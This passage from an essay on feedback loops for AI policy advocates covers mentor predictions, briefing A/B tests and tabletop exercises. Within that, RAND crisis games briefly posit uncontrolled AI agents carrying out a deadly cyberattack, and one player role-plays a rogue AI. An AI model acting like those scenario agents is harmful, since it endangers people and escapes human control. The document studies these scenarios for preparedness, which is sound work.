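The office can matter more than the type of institution, as Nickelson's comparison of markups showed. An applicant can ask how many markups a committee held last year, or how many rules a unit finished. Think-tank work is usually slower, but a researcher there can get feedback more often by writing short memos for specific officials and asking them a month later what they did with the memos.

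People who work on standards get plenty of written replies but see few standards finished, since an international standard commonly takes about three years. Agency staff go through fewer feedback cycles than legislative staff, but they learn more about a policy's effects because enforcement officials see how companies respond. Two years in an agency and two in a legislative office would probably teach someone more about how rules work than four years in either.

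The main argument against choosing jobs this way is that the jobs that teach the most may not have the most influence. Charbel thinks a well-briefed cabinet adviser in France is worth much more than a well-briefed MP picked at random, because the EU has already passed the main AI law and the French executive makes most of the remaining decisions. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous soon may not want to spend two years practising by briefing backbenchers. But Charbel concedes that access to the executive can disappear on election day, whereas someone who has learned to explain AI clearly can use that skill anywhere.

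Moving between jobs also has a drawback, because a person who changes jobs every year will leave before the outcome of most of their work is known. California, for example, took about twenty months to get from the first version of SB 1047 to a signed law. People who move can still learn from some of these outcomes by keeping a dated list of predictions and checking it after they leave.

### Predicting a mentor's answer

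Nanda advises new researchers to guess what a mentor will say before asking. For example, a researcher deciding between two experiments first writes down which one they expect the mentor to pick, and why. If the guess is wrong, the researcher asks about the mentor's reasoning and paraphrases it until the mentor agrees they have understood. Asking two questions a week gives a researcher about 100 answers a year, compared with about three from finished projects.

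This method is easy to use in policy work too. Before a strategy meeting, a junior advocate can write down which office the mentor will want to approach first and what objection the mentor expects. This takes a few minutes, requires no permission, and reveals cues the mentor might never have thought to mention.

But the junior advocate is learning to predict the mentor's choices. If the mentor picks the more persuasive of two messages 55 percent of the time, a junior advocate who learns to predict every choice will also be right 55 percent of the time. Their agreement may have risen from 60 to 100 percent over the year, which will feel like rapid progress to both of them. The same problem can arise when an ML mentor teaches someone to choose a research direction, but hundreds of results have corrected the mentor's views on which experiment to run next.

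A low figure like 55 percent is realistic for some political judgments. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested whether people who work in politics can tell which messages will change voters' minds. They measured the effects of 172 real messages on 21 issues among about 23,000 survey participants, some of whom saw no message, and then asked 1,524 practitioners to predict the results. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that the practitioners did barely better than chance, although 91 percent had worked directly on messaging. Neither experience nor knowledge of the issue helped. Practitioners did judge more realistically than the public how persuadable people are in general, much as nudge-unit staff knew the average effect of a nudge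 but not which nudges would work best.

There may be little for a mentor to know about what makes a message persuasive. Hewitt et al. (2024) analysed 617 political advertisements that American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. The ads differed only modestly in how well they persuaded, and common theories of good advertising explained little of the difference. Some features that were associated with stronger effects in 2018 were not in 2020.

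Mentors can predict better than this. *Politicizing mask-wearing*, a study of seven messages that encouraged Americans to wear masks, found that academics and behavioural science practitioners predicted the effects better than laypeople, though all three groups overestimated them. Both studies also concern the public, whereas a mentor who has dealt with the same committee chair for six years has had much better feedback on that chair than campaign consultants get on voters.

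A junior colleague can find out how good a mentor's judgment is by having both of them write down predictions about questions that will soon have an answer. The cases where they disagree are the informative ones. Suppose they disagree 15 times in a year and the mentor is right 12 times. If the two were equally good, the mentor would do that well only about 2 percent of the time, so the junior colleague should probably defer on questions of that kind. If the mentor is right only 8 times, the junior colleague should still listen to the mentor's reasons but give little weight to the mentor's seniority.

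### Two versions of a briefing

A briefer who wants to know whether a new opening works better can toss a coin before each meeting to decide between it and the old one. Otherwise, the briefer will tend to save the new opening for offices that seem receptive, which will make it look better than it is.

Unfortunately, it takes a lot of meetings to get a clear answer. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of offices that respond to each version. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, each version needs approximately

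*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

offices. Suppose 20 percent of offices sign a statement after the old briefing and 33 percent would sign after the new one, which is about the share that signed in ControlAI's first 70 briefings. Then *n* = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.221) / 0.0169, or about 177 offices for each version. That makes 354 meetings, more than most campaigns ever hold, and at eight a month they would take nearly four years.

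Earlier responses are often easier to test. The rates in this table are invented.

| Response | Old version | New version | Offices per version | Time at eight meetings a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the statement | 20% | 33% | 177 | 44 months |
| Asks for a follow-up document | 40% | 60% | 94 | 24 months |
| Can explain the proposal correctly a week later | 30% | 60% | 39 | 10 months |

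These responses are easier to test because the difference between the versions is larger. Being common is not enough, because a response that rose from 50 to 63 percent, the same 13 points as for signatures, would still require about 224 offices per version. A change in the opening affects what people understand more directly than what they sign, so understanding is a good place to look for a large difference. But a briefing can be easier to follow and no more likely to win support, so it makes sense to keep recording signatures as well.

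*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a large test of this kind. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to send each of about 7,300 US state legislators one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, some gave expert information, and some only introduced the think tank. Legislators who got a story were 30 percent more likely to click on the material or sign up for a webinar than those who got only the introduction, and expert information worked about as well.

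Schiff and Schiff describe the stories as being as persuasive as expertise, but a click shows interest rather than agreement. Their result supports putting a story in an invitation, but it is only weak evidence that the story would win a vote. A small organisation also couldn't detect an effect of that size in its meetings. If 10 percent of legislators responded to the plain email, a 30 percent increase would raise that to 13 percent, and by the formula, detecting the difference would require about 1,770 legislators per version.

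An organisation with several requests can learn more from each meeting. In Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes using a design similar to that of his lobbying experiments with Camp. About 75 legislators each received information on four of 16 bills. Zelizer could then compare those four bills with the other 12 for the same legislator, which removes much of the noise that comes from some legislators supporting nearly everything. The design yields 1,200 legislator-bill pairs. These provide less information than 1,200 separate legislators would, because one person's decisions resemble each other, but much more than 75 would.

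Small tests can help a briefer choose between two pitches that take the same effort. With 20 offices per version and the signature rates above, the better version would come out ahead about 78 percent of the time and the worse one about 13 percent, with ties in the rest. A briefer who has to use one of them tomorrow should use the version that did better, but shouldn't tell colleagues that the test proved anything or base a theory of persuasion on it.

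Assigning versions by coin toss doesn't suit every setting. Supporters talk to each other, so an MP may already have heard the other version from a colleague. Randomising also doesn't work with only three or four officials who know each other well.

### Simulated experience

When real cases come too slowly, a practitioner can practise on artificial ones. In *Experiencing simulated outcomes*, Hogarth and Soyer (2010) gave people seven well-known probability problems of a kind that most people get wrong. When participants used a simulator that showed outcomes one at a time, even those who knew little statistics answered accurately. A second experiment, in which people used a statistical analysis to make investment decisions, had a similar result. Hogarth and colleagues later described this as engineering a kind environment, and noted that participants were also confident in their answers.

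Practitioners can use a spreadsheet to simulate some of the probabilities they tend to misjudge. If they simulate the six links from a memo to an avoided harm, giving each a 70 percent chance of success, they will see most campaigns fail and may stop assuming that a good first meeting means a law is nearly passed. They can also simulate the small briefing test 100 times and see the worse pitch win about 13 times.

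These simulators teach accurately because their designers know the correct probabilities. In a tabletop exercise, where people play officials or companies in an imagined crisis, the organisers decide what happens next, but nobody knows how likely that would be in reality.

RAND, an American policy research institute, has run several such exercises on AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions in which officials, former officials and analysts played the president's senior security advisers. In the first round, a cyberattack of unknown origin had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Players found that the best response to an attack by China was incompatible with the best response to an attack by a rogue AI, for which they would want China's help. In the second round, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, and the facilitator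 asked them to look back at their first answers.

That gives players a complete cycle in an afternoon, but Smith and colleagues wrote the ending, and they deliberately emphasised the risk of losing control of AI. A player who blamed China was wrong only within the story. If that player becomes quicker to suspect AI in a real attack, they have learned something that nobody has evidence for. But players also discovered that they had no quick way to establish who was behind an attack, and this would have been true whichever culprit the organisers had chosen. Organisers could run the same first round with different endings and keep only the lessons that hold in every version.

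*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent set of exercises, in which 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals used a fictional, government-funded AI model to carry out cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for declaring a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. This, too, is a lesson about their own preparation, and it depends little on whether the scenario was realistic.

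Players may also leave with the opinions they brought. Another scenario in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series involved a race between the United States and China. Players who worried most about falling behind recommended speeding up, while those who worried most about safety recommended seeking an understanding with China. Each group could easily have felt that the exercise had confirmed its view.

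Outsiders can read too much into a game as well. *Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop game about competition between AI companies and states. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the project "validates growing alarm" that competition will lead to reckless use of unsafe technology. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Their experience is a good source of ideas about how a race might go wrong. But if most games end badly, the reason could be the rules, the players or the facilitators' choices. Playing more games under similar rules would not separate these from the real dangers of a race.

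Games can change minds. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is a first-person account by someone who played a rogue AI in an exercise based on *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress. Such a change may not make a player's judgment more accurate, and RAND ran its exercises for a different purpose, to find out what officials would need in a crisis. An organiser could test whether playing improves accuracy by asking players to forecast real events over the following year and comparing their results with those of similar people who had not played.

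### Finished cases, including failures

Using real cases avoids the problem of invented endings. A colleague can compile the public record of a bill up to some date before its outcome and ask a newcomer to predict what happened next. The newcomer writes down a forecast and a reason, then reads the outcome before moving on to the next bill. Working through ten obscure bills in an afternoon may show a newcomer as many outcomes as following one committee for a year. Famous bills don't suit this exercise because the newcomer probably already knows how they ended.

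Policy organisations that train staff only on their victories can teach them the wrong lessons. Hogarth and colleagues point out a similar problem in investing. Investment companies drop their worst funds, so anyone who studies the remaining ones will overestimate past returns. Suppose 10 of 100 policy campaigns succeed, and 8 of the 10 had a well-known scientist as a spokesperson. Staff who study only those 10 may conclude that the spokesperson helped, even if 72 of the 90 failed campaigns, also 80 percent, had one too. Drawing cases at random from a full list, such as every AI bill introduced in a session, prevents this mistake.

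Case files have limits. The public record leaves out private promises, so a newcomer may conclude that an outcome was random when insiders could have predicted it. An old file may also describe a chair who has since left. No file shows whether an advocate's work changed the outcome.

### Private work and the missing correction loop

Much policy advice is private, and poor private advice can go uncorrected for years. The commenter who doubted CeSIA's share in larger outcomes also raised this objection with Charbel. Bad public work attracts criticism, fails visibly and damages its author's reputation, but none of this happens with a bad memo that only one official reads. The commenter added that if only a handful of officials matter, one organisation's poor work can also make them unwilling to listen to others, who may never learn why.

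Charbel argues for confidentiality on the grounds that officials speak more freely with people they trust. An official who fears that a question will appear in a newsletter won't ask it, and the adviser then learns less about what the official needs. The official may also get worse advice, because an adviser can be blunter in private about a flaw in a minister's plan. Charbel says CeSIA takes advice from politically experienced people, which provides some correction.

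The commenter proposed that advisers set out what they believe and why, so that officials base their trust on the quality of the reasoning rather than on political cover. The proposal did not call for less private work. Explaining their reasoning would help officials judge a memo, but officials who know little about AI may still miss a technical mistake.

Organisations can get outside criticism without publishing everything. A reviewer from another organisation could read a sample of memos in confidence, including some that the adviser did not choose. An adviser could publish a memo's argument after the decision, without identifying the official. Former officials have less reason to be polite and could say which advice was useless. Reviewers from the same small community may share the adviser's assumptions, so at least one should be someone who tends to disagree with the adviser.

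Once something is public, criticism can improve it quickly, as when the commenter's doubts led Charbel to clarify the list of outcomes. But that list was a public description of the work, and the commenter still couldn't read the memos themselves.

Review also needs time that busy advocates rarely set aside. Borges Farfan, Ahmad and Gutierrez (2025), who evaluate advocacy for the consultancy ORS Impact, recommend reserving time to reflect between collecting information and reporting it. They also prefer a few focused questions to many broad ones. Their advice comes from experience rather than a test, but the timing makes sense because people find it harder to change their minds after telling a funder what happened.

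### When people pursue the signal

Each of these practices produces quick feedback, and people start trying to make that feedback more favorable. A briefer can raise the sign-up rate by visiting only friendly offices. A junior colleague can learn to agree with the mentor. An adviser can make only requests that officials are sure to accept, which is close to Alfour's objection to counting citations.

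Requests that an office is very likely to accept also teach very little. If *p* is the chance that the office will say yes, the expected information in its answer is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. A request with an even chance gives 1 bit, and one with a 95 percent chance gives about 0.29. An adviser whose acceptance rate climbs from 50 to 95 percent therefore learns less than a third as much from each answer, on average. The adviser may have become much better at the job or stopped asking for anything difficult.

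Hogarth and colleagues describe a related problem among managers, who notice when an employee falls short of a task but not how much more the employee could have done. An adviser who never hears "no" likewise doesn't know how much more the official would have accepted. One remedy is to write down, before each meeting, the strongest request the organisation considered but decided not to make. If that list keeps growing while officials accept a larger share of the requests it does make, the organisation is probably choosing easy requests. Where an outright refusal would damage a relationship, the adviser can ask the official to describe the strongest version of the request they could defend.

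It also helps to check who the feedback comes from. Charbel reports that CeSIA studied its LinkedIn account and found that the vast majority of its likes came from people already in its community. Only direct messages had reached policymakers so far. A team that spent a year trying to get more likes could have seen them rise steadily while reaching hardly anyone new.

The most reliable check is to compare the quick signal with what happens at the next step. Suppose 40 offices offered to help last year and 20 of them later acted. This year, after the team made offers of help its target, 80 offices offered and 22 acted. The share that followed through fell from 50 to 28 percent. This may only mean that the team reached less committed offices, but an offer is now weaker evidence that an office will act.

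Funders can make this worse. Charbel suspects that private work goes underfunded because funders can't see it, and organisations that suspect the same have good reason to produce work that is easy to count. Borges Farfan and colleagues warn that counting policy wins misses much of what advocates achieve, such as coalitions between groups that usually disagree. But organisations can easily announce a coalition, and its worth is hard to judge. Funders could instead ask each organisation for three predictions it got wrong and what it changed as a result. Organisations would learn to prepare good answers to this question too, but to do so they would need to write down predictions in advance.
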